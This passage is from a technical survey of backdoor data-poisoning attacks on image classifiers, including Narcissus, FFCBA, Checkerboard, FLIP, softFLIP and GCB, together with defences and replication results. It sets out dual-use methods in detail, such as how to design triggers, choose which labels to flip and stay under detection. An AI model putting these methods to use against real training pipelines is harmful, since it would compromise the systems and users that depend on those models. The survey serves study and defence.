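The attacks so far use a trigger that has nothing to do with the target class. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why they need so many images. In Narcissus, the attacker computes one pattern $\delta$ that makes target-class images look even more typical of their class to a surrogate model:

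$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{x \in D_t} \ell\big(f_{\text{surrogate}}(x+\delta),\, t\big),$$

where $D_t$ holds images of the target class $t$. Turner and colleagues raise the loss on the correct label so that the network needs the trigger. Zeng and colleagues lower it so that the trigger agrees with what the network is already learning. Their attacker needs no training images from other classes, only target-class images and some public images of a related kind for the surrogate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, poisoning 0.05% of the training set gave 85.81% attack success. Earlier clean-label attacks managed 1.72% at the same rate.

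*FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to every class at once. A trigger generator takes an image and the name of a class, and produces a faint pattern for that pair. The attacker can then choose at test time which wrong class the classifier gives. Yin and colleagues had tried to get the same effect from Narcissus by computing a separate pattern for each class, but average attack success was only 11.13%.

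They train the generator against a surrogate with a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}}.$$

The output loss is low when the surrogate assigns the altered image to the target class. The latent loss measures the distance between the image's features and the average features of that class, so that all triggers for one class resemble one another inside the network. The visual loss keeps the pattern faint. In FSBA, the first version of the attack, the attacker disturbs images with fine detail from other pictures, and the generator learns to restore their class. In FMBA, the generator first learns to move images of other classes into the target class and then trains on target-class images.

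Both versions poison 0.4% of the training set, or 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 in each class. On ResNet-18, FSBA had a success rate of 99.75% and a clean accuracy of 86.01%, while FMBA had a success rate of 99.93% and a clean accuracy of 86.03%. Each attack lowered clean accuracy by about 1.2 points. When the surrogate was a ResNet-18 and the victim was a vision transformer, a different type of network, FSBA's success rate fell to 74.14% while FMBA's stayed at 99.88%.

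Triggers optimised in this way can cause even unpoisoned networks to assign many images to the chosen class. Yin and colleagues tested FMBA on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and unpoisoned networks assigned 29.72% and 27.28% of triggered images to the chosen class. Those networks had different designs from the surrogate. The rate would probably be higher on an unpoisoned network of the surrogate's own design, because the generator trained against that design. Yin and colleagues don't report this rate for CIFAR-10, so it is unknown how much of the 99% on that dataset comes from the poison.

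### A checkerboard on 20 images

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues dropped the surrogate and the optimisation and calculated a good trigger on paper. They look for the pattern $\delta$ that stands out most from the ordinary variation between photographs:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 1}\; \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how pixel values vary together in natural images, and its inverse gives most weight to patterns that these images rarely contain. Estimating $\Sigma$ would require data, so it is replaced with the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The best pattern is then the one with the largest total squared difference between neighbours. If each pixel is between −1 and 1, a pair of neighbours contributes at most $(1-(-1))^2 = 4$ to this total. A checkerboard of single pixels reaches 4 for every horizontal or vertical pair, so no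 other pattern has a higher total.

They added this pattern to 20 CIFAR-10 images (0.04% of the training set) with a perturbation budget of 10/255, so no colour value changed by more than 10. Attack success was 95.72%, compared with the floor of 5.20% for this trigger, and clean accuracy did not suffer. Averaged over all ten target classes, attack success was 93.04%. On CIFAR-100, poisoning 50 images gave 96.39% attack success, with clean accuracy of 76.66% compared with 76.78% for an unpoisoned network. A single poisoned CIFAR-10 image gave 74.41% attack success.

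The theory explains why the checkerboard comes first, but not the order of the other patterns. Yang and colleagues tested several of them under the same conditions. The scores below come from counting neighbouring pairs on a 32-by-32 grid.

| Pattern | Total score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 7,936 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 84.01% |
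| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 3,968 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 3,840 | 33.93% |
| Random light and dark pixels | about 3,968 | 4.15% |

Stripes and random pixels have the same average score, but their success rates differ by up to 80 points, so regularity probably matters too. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so a repeating pattern activates the same filters many times. Random crops during training also shift the overlay, which puts a random pattern out of alignment but preserves the structure of a checkerboard. The earlier calculation showed that a sum over all pixels can easily detect a random overlay of about this strength, but a network evidently does not learn that sum from 20 correctly labelled images.

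Attack success also depended on the type of network. With 20 poisoned images, it was 92.13% on VGG16 and 98.83% on DenseNet-121, both convolutional networks, but 35.77% on ViT-Small, a transformer. Using 100 poisoned images raised success on ViT-Small only to 53.58%. The transformers also had lower clean accuracy, and Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is too small to train them well from scratch.

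### Whether a clean-label attack needs a surrogate

Many of the stronger clean-label attacks before Checkerboard trained a surrogate model or optimised the trigger. Yang and colleagues compared these attacks with Checkerboard on CIFAR-10. With 20 poisoned images, they gave every attack in their table the same perturbation budget of 10/255. With 500, they used the published settings for the older attacks and a budget of 16/255 for the checkerboard.

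| Attack | Surrogate | Clean accuracy, 20 images | Attack success, 20 images | Attack success, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | yes | 94.32% | 0.57% | 23.12% |
| Sine wave | no | 94.72% | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Narcissus | yes | 95.25% | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Checkerboard | no | 94.55% | 95.72% | 100% |

At 500 images, a sine wave from 2019 beats two attacks that need a surrogate, which already cast doubt on the belief that effective attacks need one. Checkerboard refutes that belief for small numbers of images as well, at least for convolutional networks on CIFAR. Making its poisoned images took less than 0.1 seconds, while attacks that depend on surrogates or heavy optimisation generally took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds. Yang and colleagues also used numerical optimisation to compute a black-and-white pattern from all 50,000 training images. The pattern looked like an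 irregular checkerboard and reached 93.48%, so the extra data and computing did not improve the result in this case.

The table is less reliable as a ranking of the older attacks. The inventors of a competing attack ran the tests, and the 20-image conditions are far from what the older methods were designed for. The label-consistent attack also does much worse here with 500 images than it did with 300 in Turner and colleagues' tests.

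Optimisation may still be useful when the victim processes images before classifying them. Strong blurring cut the checkerboard trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero, because blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Yang and colleagues recovered success rates of 51% to 71% by switching to 2-by-2 blocks and poisoning 100 images, and more than 98% by also doubling the trigger's strength at test time. The attack still takes little effort, but the attacker must expect the blur and poison five times as many images.

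### Whether a trigger differs from a natural feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature using the data alone, so the many defences that treat poisoned images as outliers cannot work in general. They pasted hats onto ImageNet cats without changing the labels. Networks trained on these images became more likely to classify other things as cats when a hat appeared on them. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible, and a detector that removed them would also have to remove images with other rare but genuine features.

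An attacker may not need to change the training set at all. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". For CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues cite an earlier finding that adding antlers to other images makes networks more likely to answer "deer". (Label-only attacks also exploit features already in the images, but they do so by changing labels.)

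They conclude that every defence must assume something about either the clean data or the attack. Results from the attack papers support this. Spectral Signatures, a defence from 2018, assumes that poisoned images form a separate group in the network's features. It found none of the 20 checkerboard images in CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean ones. It also found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of ten class pairs when tested against the hidden trigger on ImageNet.

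The argument is sound for hats and antlers but weaker for a checkerboard, which is very easy to tell apart from natural features if one assumes that neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually alike. Yang and colleagues chose the pattern because photographs lack it. When they estimated the checkerboard in each test image and subtracted it, attack success fell from 95.72% to 50.04% with no loss of clean accuracy, although doubling the trigger's strength brought it back to 89.19%. Khaddaj and colleagues could fairly reply that this defence also relies on an assumption. The assumption is mild, but in practice a defender must choose it before knowing the trigger.

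Testing a trigger on a network trained without poison also helps show whether it was planted or occurs naturally. Antlers still work as a trigger on such a network, but the checkerboard has little effect. This test requires a training set known to be clean, which is more information than Khaddaj and colleagues assume is available.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average performance on images with a given feature when $k$ other images with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is then

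$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the gain from one more example. If some other feature were stronger, they reason, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer the weaker one. To illustrate the measure, they put a small red square with a false label on 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the set.

The checkerboard fits the assumption well when measured by attack success instead. The first poisoned image adds about 69 points, and the next 19 add about 1.1 points each. But Khaddaj and colleagues' measure uses the labelled training images that contain the feature. In a clean-label attack, these are real deer labelled "deer", and a network classifies most of them correctly whether or not it has learned the trigger. The measured gain could therefore be small even though the trigger works well on trucks. Label-consistent attacks should be less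 affected, because their poisoned images are hard to classify without the trigger.

### What the attack papers found about later training

Whether a trigger relies on planted or natural features affects how long it lasts. Clean CIFAR-10 images include deer with antlers, so fine-tuning on them keeps reinforcing the link between antlers and "deer". Zeng and colleagues similarly claim that the Narcissus trigger contains features as persistent as those of the target class, so any attempt to remove it would damage clean accuracy first. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they tested FFCBA against Fine-Pruning, a defence that deletes neurons that are rarely active on clean images. At every stage of pruning, attack success fell by less than clean accuracy. However, part of the remaining attack success may have been the floor for FFCBA's triggers.

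Zeng and colleagues' explanation does not apply to the checkerboard, which has a low floor and no counterpart in clean photographs. Yang and colleagues found that the checkerboard backdoor survived fine-tuning on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images with FT-SAM, a method that puts extra pressure on neurons with large weights, on the assumption that they store the backdoor. Attack success went from 95.72% to 94.81%, and clean accuracy was 94.54%. One possible reason is that clean images hardly ever activate whatever detects the checkerboard, so fine-tuning changes it little. Since a backdoor can survive fine-tuning without using the features of its target class, high attack success afterwards is weak evidence for Zeng and colleagues' explanation.

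## Demonstrations that flip labels and leave images untouched

An attacker who can only flip labels has to plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in any training image. Flipping labels at random is not very effective. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) relabelled randomly chosen CIFAR-10 trucks as "deer", then tested the trained network on trucks with a faint sine wave added across the whole image as the trigger. With 1,500 labels flipped, the network classified 23.0% of these trucks as deer. Its clean accuracy was 90.04%, compared with 92.38% for a network trained on correct labels.

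Some of that 23.0% is probably unrelated to the wave. The flips put the "deer" label on 30% of the training trucks, so the network may call some trucks deer with or without a trigger. When Jha and colleagues relabeled all 5,000 training trucks as deer, attack success reached 94.9% and clean accuracy fell to 82.97%. A network that misclassified every test truck and did as well as before on everything else would have about the same clean accuracy. This network had learned to label trucks as deer even without the wave.

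Jha and colleagues then used their own method, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), to choose which 1,500 labels to flip. Attack success rose to 99.8%, and clean accuracy was 89.87%, almost the same as with random flips. The number of wrong labels mostly determines how much accuracy falls, while whether the network also acquires a backdoor depends on which images are mislabeled.

### How wrong labels can teach a trigger

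Suppose some trucks in the training set have faint vertical stripes, from a fence or a corrugated trailer, and the attacker relabels exactly those trucks as "deer". The network can learn to use the stripes to separate the trucks labelled "deer" from those labelled "truck". At test time, the attacker adds stripes to any truck so that the network classifies it as "deer". The attacker doesn't need to alter the training images because they already contain weak, natural versions of the trigger. If the attacker relabels trucks at random instead, no feature separates the two groups, and the network can only memorise individual images.

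Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, follow this recipe quite literally. They score every CIFAR-10 image on a three-by-three square of pixels in the bottom right corner:

$$g(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{3} \langle K, x_c \rangle.$$

Here $x_c$ is the square in colour channel $c$, $K$ holds nine random weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The attacker relabels the 5% of images with the highest scores as "frog". At test time, the attacker wants to raise an image's score to $s$, the median score of the relabelled images. Adding $aK$ to the square in all three channels raises the score by $3a\lVert K\rVert^2$, so the attacker needs

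$$a = \frac{s - g(x)}{3\lVert K\rVert^2}.$$

A limit on the size of the change keeps the edit hard to see, which means that some images fall short of $s$.

A ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, classified 89.9% of test images with naturally high scores as frogs, but only 48.2% of the edited images. On a small transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. If high scores are as common in the test set as in the training set, about 450 of the 9,000 test images of other classes have them, and the ResNet-20 misclassifies about 400 of those as frogs even with no attacker present. This could lower clean accuracy by up to four percentage points.

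### How FLIP turns a trigger into a list of labels

In Rong and colleagues' design, the attacker has to accept whatever trigger the random weights produce. With FLIP, the attacker chooses the trigger and target class, and the method then searches for labels that will plant that backdoor.

The attacker first trains expert models, which are ordinary backdoored networks. For the truck example, the attacker copies all 5,000 truck images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them "deer", and adds them to the clean training set. Each expert trains for 20 epochs, and the attacker saves its weights every 50 steps. The attacker uses the experts only to record how the weights change while a network learns the backdoor, and the victim never receives them.

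Trajectory matching, the middle stage, looks for labels that move the weights in the same way without any triggered images. The attacker gives each clean image a soft label, a list of ten probabilities instead of a single class, and takes two separate training steps from the same saved weights $\theta_k$. One step uses a batch from the expert's own training, triggered trucks included, and ends at $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the triggers removed and the soft labels in place of the expert's labels, and ends at $\phi_{k+1}$. The loss compares the two end points:

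$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$

In a network with only two weights, if the expert moves from (0, 0) to (3, 4) and training on the soft labels leads to (3, 3), the loss is 1/25, or 0.04. If the soft labels did not move the weights at all, the loss would be 1. The attacker repeatedly adjusts the soft labels to lower the loss. If the loss were zero at every step, training on clean images with these labels would reproduce the expert exactly, including its backdoor. In practice, the match is imperfect and the victim's network drifts away from the expert's path.

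Annotators normally supply one class per image, so the attacker finally rounds the soft labels to hard ones. The method stores each soft label as ten scores, which it converts to probabilities when needed. Here are invented scores for one truck, leaving out six classes with lower values:

| Class | Truck (true class) | Deer | Automobile | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after matching | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

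For each image, the attacker subtracts the score of the true class from the highest wrong score. A truck that scores 3.4 for "deer" and 2.1 for "truck" gets 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3. The attacker ranks all 50,000 images by this difference and, starting from the top, flips as many labels as the budget allows, changing each to the image's highest-scoring wrong class. With a budget of 1,500 flips, this truck becomes a "deer" if 1.3 is among the 1,500 highest values. A truck that scores 4.0 for "truck" and 1.5 for "deer" gets −2.5 and would normally keep its label.

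The rule does not refer to trucks or deer. Dey and Islam counted the flips in the truck-to-deer attack and found that, of the 1,500, 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 changed the label to "deer". A defence that looks for poison in only one class, or under only one label, will therefore miss some of it.

The chosen trucks seem to share something in how a partly trained network responds to them, not simply a resemblance to the wave. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,500 trucks whose pixels matched the wave best, attack success was 32.0%, not much better than with random flips. FLIP's labels reached only 22.4% when the experts had not trained at all, but 86.8% after a single epoch of expert training.

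### FLIP's results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The table shows results for a ResNet-32 with the sine wave as the trigger. The attack success rates cover only test images of trucks.

| Labels flipped | FLIP: clean accuracy | FLIP: attack success | Random trucks: clean accuracy | Random trucks: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38% | 0.1% | – | – |
| 300 | 92.09% | 54.9% | – | – |
| 500 | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.71% | 7.7% |
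| 1,000 | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.95% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.87% | 99.8% | 90.04% | 23.0% |

The last 500 flips barely raise the success rate and lower clean accuracy by 0.8 points, so an attacker with this trigger would do better to stop at 1,000. The attack is somewhat weaker when aimed at all nine other classes instead of only trucks, with 88.9% success at 1,000 flips and 95.6% at 1,500.

How well label flipping works depends heavily on the trigger. A black and white patch in all four corners reached 95.3% with only 300 flipped labels. A trigger that recolours three pixels reached just 29.9% with 1,500, even though an attacker who can stamp images plants small triggers easily. The account above suggests that this is because some natural images partly share the features that a wave or a high-contrast patch adds, whereas few contain anything like three particular pixels in three particular colours.

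Attack success also depends on the victim's network. With 1,500 flipped labels and the sine-wave trigger, the attack succeeded 82.4% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 69.5% on a VGG-19. The experts in the VGG-19 test were also VGG-19 networks, so the lower rate wasn't caused by the attacker guessing the wrong architecture.

On CIFAR-100, Jha and colleagues flipped 1,500 labels and reached 95.2% attack success on a ResNet-32, while clean accuracy fell from 78.96% to 76.64%. Their attack used the dataset's broad groups of classes, making the model classify triggered images of "large man-made outdoor things" as "fruit and vegetables". Each group has 2,500 training images, but a single class has only 500, which gives an attacker far fewer to choose from. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks on the full 100-class task.

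All these attackers knew the victim's training images. An attacker who knew 60% of them still reached 92.4% attack success on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flips, but one who knew 20% reached only 21.8%. A crowd worker who labels a small share of the data is therefore a much weaker attacker than a firm that labels all of it. Computing power is less of an obstacle. An attack that used one expert instead of 50 still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and training that expert and finding the labels took under an hour on one graphics card.

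Researchers disagree about how well the labels work on a network whose design differs from the experts'. Jha and colleagues computed labels with ResNet-32 experts and got 98.0% attack success on a ResNet-18, but 40.2% on a large pretrained transformer when they trained only its last layer. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared FLIP with their own attack. FLIP got 86.3% on a network close to the experts' design but 3.4% on a transformer, and they concluded that it fails whenever the designs differ. Jha and colleagues' 98.0% result rules out that general claim. Xu, Yang and colleagues' test was harder, since the trigger had to work on images from every class except the target, but that alone cannot explain the fall to 3.4%.

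The average loss of clean accuracy also doesn't show which classes are most affected. In a test by Xu and colleagues with a single source class, FLIP lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points within the source class. An owner who checks accuracy class by class would have a fair chance of noticing the drop.

### A replication, and how to find the flipped labels

In October 2026, Dey and Islam repeated part of this work with 1,500 flips on a ResNet-32. They reproduced the sine wave result, measuring 99.73% attack success and 89.47% clean accuracy over three training runs, against the original 99.8% and 89.87%. With the corner patch, attack success was 32.4% instead of the published 99.9%, though clean accuracy was nearly identical at 89.94%, against 89.91%.

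They attribute the difference to putting the patch in one corner, while the published figure is for a patch in all four, so the two numbers are for different attacks. Their clean accuracy matches the published one, which makes a general fault in their training set-up unlikely. The 32.4% comes from a single run and neither refutes nor confirms the original result, but it fits the pattern for small triggers. Three altered pixels gave 29.9%, nine gave 32.4%, and the 36 pixels of the four-corner patch gave 99.9%. These triggers also differ in contrast and position, so size may not be the whole reason.

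Dey and Islam also attacked three other pairs of classes, including dog to cat, where the clean-model floor is 0.061, compared with 0.001 for truck to deer. They used these attacks to study how an owner with no trusted data could find the flipped labels before training. A common check counts how many of the 20 images most similar to a given image carry a different label. Similarity is measured using a network's features, and Dey and Islam changed only which network supplied them. For dogs relabelled as cats, the chance that a flipped image looked more suspicious than an unflipped one was 0.546 with features from the network trained on the flipped labels, where guessing would give 0.5. It rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels.

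The poisoned network does badly because it has already rearranged its features to fit the wrong labels. A dog that it learned to call a cat now sits among the cats. As a control, Dey and Islam trained a network of the same design on correct labels, and its features gave 0.995. So features learned from labels are excellent for this purpose, unless the labels in question helped to shape them. (No owner could use the control in practice, because anyone who has the correct labels has nothing to audit.)

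They then deleted suspicious images and trained a new network on the rest. The audit in this table uses DINOv2 features and flags an image when its features are closer to the average of another class than to the average of its labelled class. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, searches the features of the poisoned network.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Floor |
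|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% | 0.1% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% | 0.1% |
| Truck to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% | 0.1% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% | 6.1% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% | 6.1% |
| Dog to cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% | 6.1% |

The audit reduces attack success to the floor for trucks but leaves it about 18 points above the floor for dogs. Dey and Islam attribute the difference to the images. In DINOv2's features, cats make up at least half of the nearest neighbours of 265 training dogs, so labelling those dogs as cats raises little suspicion. No truck has that large a share of deer among its neighbours. By this reasoning, the audit should work fully wherever the count is zero, but they tested only one of the 29 such pairs in CIFAR-10.

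DINOv2 learned from web photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, so its features may be far less helpful for medical scans or satellite images. An attacker who knows about the audit can also choose flips that pass it, and the audit found 1.4% of such an attacker's flips on the dog-to-cat pair. However, evading the audit weakened the attack in a related test, where it succeeded less than 30% of the time even without any deletions.

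### Choosing a trigger that suits the images

FLIP is weak with three-pixel triggers, which suggests looking for a better trigger instead of better labels. Xu and colleagues do this in an attack called Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB). They train a generator to produce two versions of any image, one plain and one triggered. A second network penalises versions that do not look like real photographs, which pushes the generator towards features already in the dataset. A third network, the recogniser, learns to tell the two versions apart, and the generator scores better when this is easy. All three networks receive the image's class, which steers the generator towards varying something other than the class. On CIFAR-10, the generator usually varied colour.

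The attacker then runs the recogniser on the real training images and relabels those that look most like the triggered version. At test time, the generator adds the trigger to a new image. The attacker must give it the image's true class, which they can normally tell by looking.

Xu and colleagues give a simple bound on how well this must work:

$$\text{attack success} \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \varepsilon.$$

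Here $\delta$ is the share of images like the relabelled ones that the network fails to assign to the target class. The distance $\varepsilon$ between those images and the triggered images is the largest difference in how often any property occurs in the two groups. Being assigned to the target class is one such property, so the success rates on the two groups can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The corner-square attack on the ResNet-20 succeeded on 89.9% of natural images and 48.2% of edited ones, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.417. The edits raised the images' scores without making them much like the natural images with high scores. GCB trains its generator to reduce that distance.

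Relabelling 450 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of those outside the target class, gave 100% attack success, and relabelling 45 gave 98.5%. On CIFAR-100, relabelling 1% gave 96.7%, but 0.1% gave only 45.9%. Xu and colleagues report a loss of clean accuracy below 1% for poison rates up to 0.5%. At 1% the loss may be slightly larger, since the poisoned CIFAR-10 network scored 92.6% and an unpoisoned one in another of their experiments scored 93.9%. An attacker who knew only a tenth of the training images still reached 90.3% attack success on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.4% for FLIP.

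GCB's attacker gets these results by giving up control over the trigger and cannot choose a sticker or a particular patch in advance, which FLIP's attacker can at least try to do.

Label-only attacks also evade Anti-Backdoor Learning, the defence that looks for images a network fits unusually early. Attack success stayed at 99.0% for FLIP and 100% for GCB. In these tests, the network took more than 20 epochs to learn the FLIP backdoor, compared with 11 for BadNets and only four for GCB. With GCB, however, the network was slower to fit the relabelled training images than to respond to the generated trigger, because the trigger feature is weaker in those images.

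### What distillation and fine-tuning do to these backdoors

Jha and colleagues first tried distillation on an ordinary backdoor, planted with triggered images and false labels. The attack success rate was 99.9% for the teacher and 0.20% for the student, and their clean accuracy was 93.91% and 94.39%, respectively. The backdoor did not transfer because it barely affects the teacher's outputs on clean images, so the teacher still classifies a truck without the trigger as a truck.

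Their second attack, softFLIP, puts the trace there on purpose. It skips FLIP's rounding stage and hands the soft labels to the student, mixed with the correct ones:

$$\text{label} = \alpha \cdot \text{correct label} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{soft label from FLIP}.$$

On a ResNet-18 with the sine wave trigger, attack success was 98.7% with no correct label mixed in, 86.1% when the correct label was mixed in with weight $\alpha = 0.8$, and 33.6% at $\alpha = 0.9$. Clean accuracy in the same three settings was 92.97%, 93.67% and 93.91%. At $\alpha = 0.8$, every label gives at least 80% of its weight to the true class, so someone who checked only the teacher's top answer for each image would find no errors, and the student would still learn the backdoor.

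In softFLIP, the attacker writes the teacher's answers directly, and the student is the first network to acquire the backdoor from them. These experiments therefore do not show the same backdoor being removed in one case and persisting in the other. The softFLIP result shows that distillation is unsafe when an attacker controls the teacher, but it is not evidence that a backdoor planted in an honest owner's teacher would reach the student.

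A brief search found no test of plain fine-tuning on a label-only backdoor. In the closest test, Xu and colleagues used 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images to run FT-SAM, the modified fine-tuning method that the checkerboard backdoor survived.

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after FT-SAM | Clean accuracy after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 86.3% | 0.5% | 93.0% |
| GCB | 100% | 1.8% | 92.7% |
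| Blended | 94.1% | 51.8% | 93.2% |
| Sine wave, correct labels | 80.4% | 49.5% | 92.9% |
| BadNets | 73.8% | 1.7% | 92.8% |

Both label-only backdoors nearly vanished, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. The low figure for GCB suggests that its generated images do little to push a network without the backdoor towards the target class.

These backdoors may fade because of how they form. They depend on features of ordinary trucks, ships or birds that carried a wrong label, so every clean fine-tuning image that shows the same features with the right label contradicts the backdoor. Clean images don't contain checkerboards, so they can't contradict a checkerboard trigger in this way. A natural feature should therefore help a backdoor last only if it belongs to the target class, as antlers do for deer. This cannot be the full explanation, because the BadNets backdoor also disappeared, even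 though its patch, like a checkerboard, is absent from clean photographs.

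## Experiments that vary the trigger, the poison rate and the network

The checkerboard backdoor survived FT-SAM and the BadNets backdoor did not, but this doesn't show that a checkerboard lasts longer than a patch. The results may differ for other reasons, because only one of the attacks kept the labels correct and different groups trained the networks. In a factorial experiment, researchers avoid this problem by fixing the training recipe and training a network for every combination of the factors they want to study. If two networks differ only in the trigger, any gap in attack success comes from the trigger or from chance. The experiment can also show whether one factor changes the effect of another, for example whether a trigger works on one network but fails on another.

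### Four triggers on three networks

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared four triggers on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers, a set of 4,242 larger photographs of five kinds of flower. Two of the triggers were black squares, one in a fixed place and one in a random place in each image. The third was a sine wave across the whole image at an opacity of 0.1. The fourth was a "low-variance" overlay at an opacity of 0.5, made by taking an image from outside the training set and keeping only the components along which the training images vary least.

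The researchers planted each trigger in three networks already trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile. Each of the ten CIFAR classes and five flower classes served once as the target, which gives 4 × 3 × 15 = 180 runs.

The attacker could tamper with 76% of the data, the owner kept another 19% clean for later, and the last 5% served to test the attack. After setting aside images for validation, this left 30,400 CIFAR images for training and 7,600 for retraining. (Truong and colleagues describe the clean part as a fifth the size of the attacker's part, but 19% is a quarter of 76%.)

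In these experiments, the "poison rate" is a share of the target class. At the usual setting of 10%, about 304 of the 3,040 training images in a CIFAR class were poisoned, or 1% of the training set. Each poisoned image was a copy of a photograph from another class with the trigger added, and it replaced a real image of the target class. The original photograph stayed in its own class, so the network saw it both with the correct label and, once the trigger was added, with the target label. The two images differ only in the trigger, which probably makes the trigger easier to learn.

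The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after retraining, averaged over the ten target classes.

| Network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low-variance overlay | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74% → 4% | 61% → 4% | 90% → 6% | 55% → 5% | 69–74% → 74% |
| NasNet | 74% → 9% | 53% → 8% | 63% → 8% | 6% → 2% | 92–93% → 93% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 67% → 5% | 43% → 3% | 79% → 8% | 16% → 5% | 86–87% → 86% |

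The low-variance overlay was a fairly good trigger on ResNet-50 but useless on NasNet, so testing it on only one of them would have been misleading. The dataset also mattered. On Flowers with ResNet-50, the fixed square succeeded 75% of the time and the sine wave only 24%, whereas the sine wave did better on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because few Flowers images were poisoned, since 10% of a flower class is fewer than 100 images.

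The choice of trigger hardly affected clean accuracy except in ResNet-50, which scored 69% with the sine wave and 74% with the other triggers. All 180 networks were trained on poisoned data, so the comparison cannot measure how much the poison itself reduced accuracy.

### How much of the backdoor retraining removed

Truong and colleagues conclude that a few epochs of training on clean data make these backdoors ineffective. The backdoors weakened greatly in every network, but they remained stronger in some than in others.

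They did not measure a clean-model floor, but it is possible to estimate one. If a classifier with $K$ equally large classes makes mistakes at rate $e$, and the trigger causes no extra mistakes, the floor averaged over all target classes is

$$\frac{e}{K-1}.$$

ResNet-50 misclassified 26% of clean images after retraining, so its floor is about 2.9%. Its remaining attack success rate with the fixed square was 4%, which is close to that floor. NasNet misclassified 7% of clean images, so its floor is about 0.8%, but its remaining attack success rate was 9%, more than ten times as high. Retraining made NasNet's backdoor much weaker but probably didn't remove it. On Flowers, NasNet's attack success rate with the square was still 18% after retraining, compared with an estimated floor of about 3%.

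The owner in this experiment also had plenty of clean data. The retraining set had 7,600 images, three times as many as the 2,500 used in the FT-SAM tests, and it came from the same source as the poisoned data.

### One source class or many

In the main experiment, the poisoned images came from every class except the target. Truong and colleagues also tried taking the same number of images from a single source class, using the sine wave trigger on CIFAR-10.

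| Network | Attack success, one source class | Attack success, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58% | 97% |
| NasNet | 27% | 73% |
| NasNet-Mobile | 40% | 85% |

Clean accuracy was nearly the same either way. They suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of object, all with the same false label. This is plausible, because the wave is then the only thing the poisoned images share. If the poisoned images all show ships, the network can learn to label ships with the wave as trucks without learning to do the same for birds.

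For the same reason, the table may understate the attack with one source class. Truong and colleagues do not say whether they tested those networks on triggered images of all nine classes or only of the source class. If they used all nine, a backdoor that worked on every triggered ship but on no other images would score only 11%.

### Size, position and colour

In 2023, Abad and colleagues tried to fill gaps in this work, mainly by varying the size, position and colour of a square. They left out overlays because the square had been the most effective trigger in the earlier experiment. That was true on Flowers, but on CIFAR-10 the sine wave had worked better than the square on two of the three networks. They also called the earlier poison rates unrealistic. Their comparison lists those rates, which run up to 100%, beside their own rates of 0.5% to 2%, without converting the earlier rates from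 a share of one class to a share of the whole dataset. The earlier study's usual 10% of a class is 1% of the data, in the middle of their range.

They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels and made the square 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image. At the original size, the largest square would be about 2.6 pixels wide, slightly smaller than a three-by-three block. The three sizes, five positions, three colours, four poison rates and four networks make 720 combinations on CIFAR-10.

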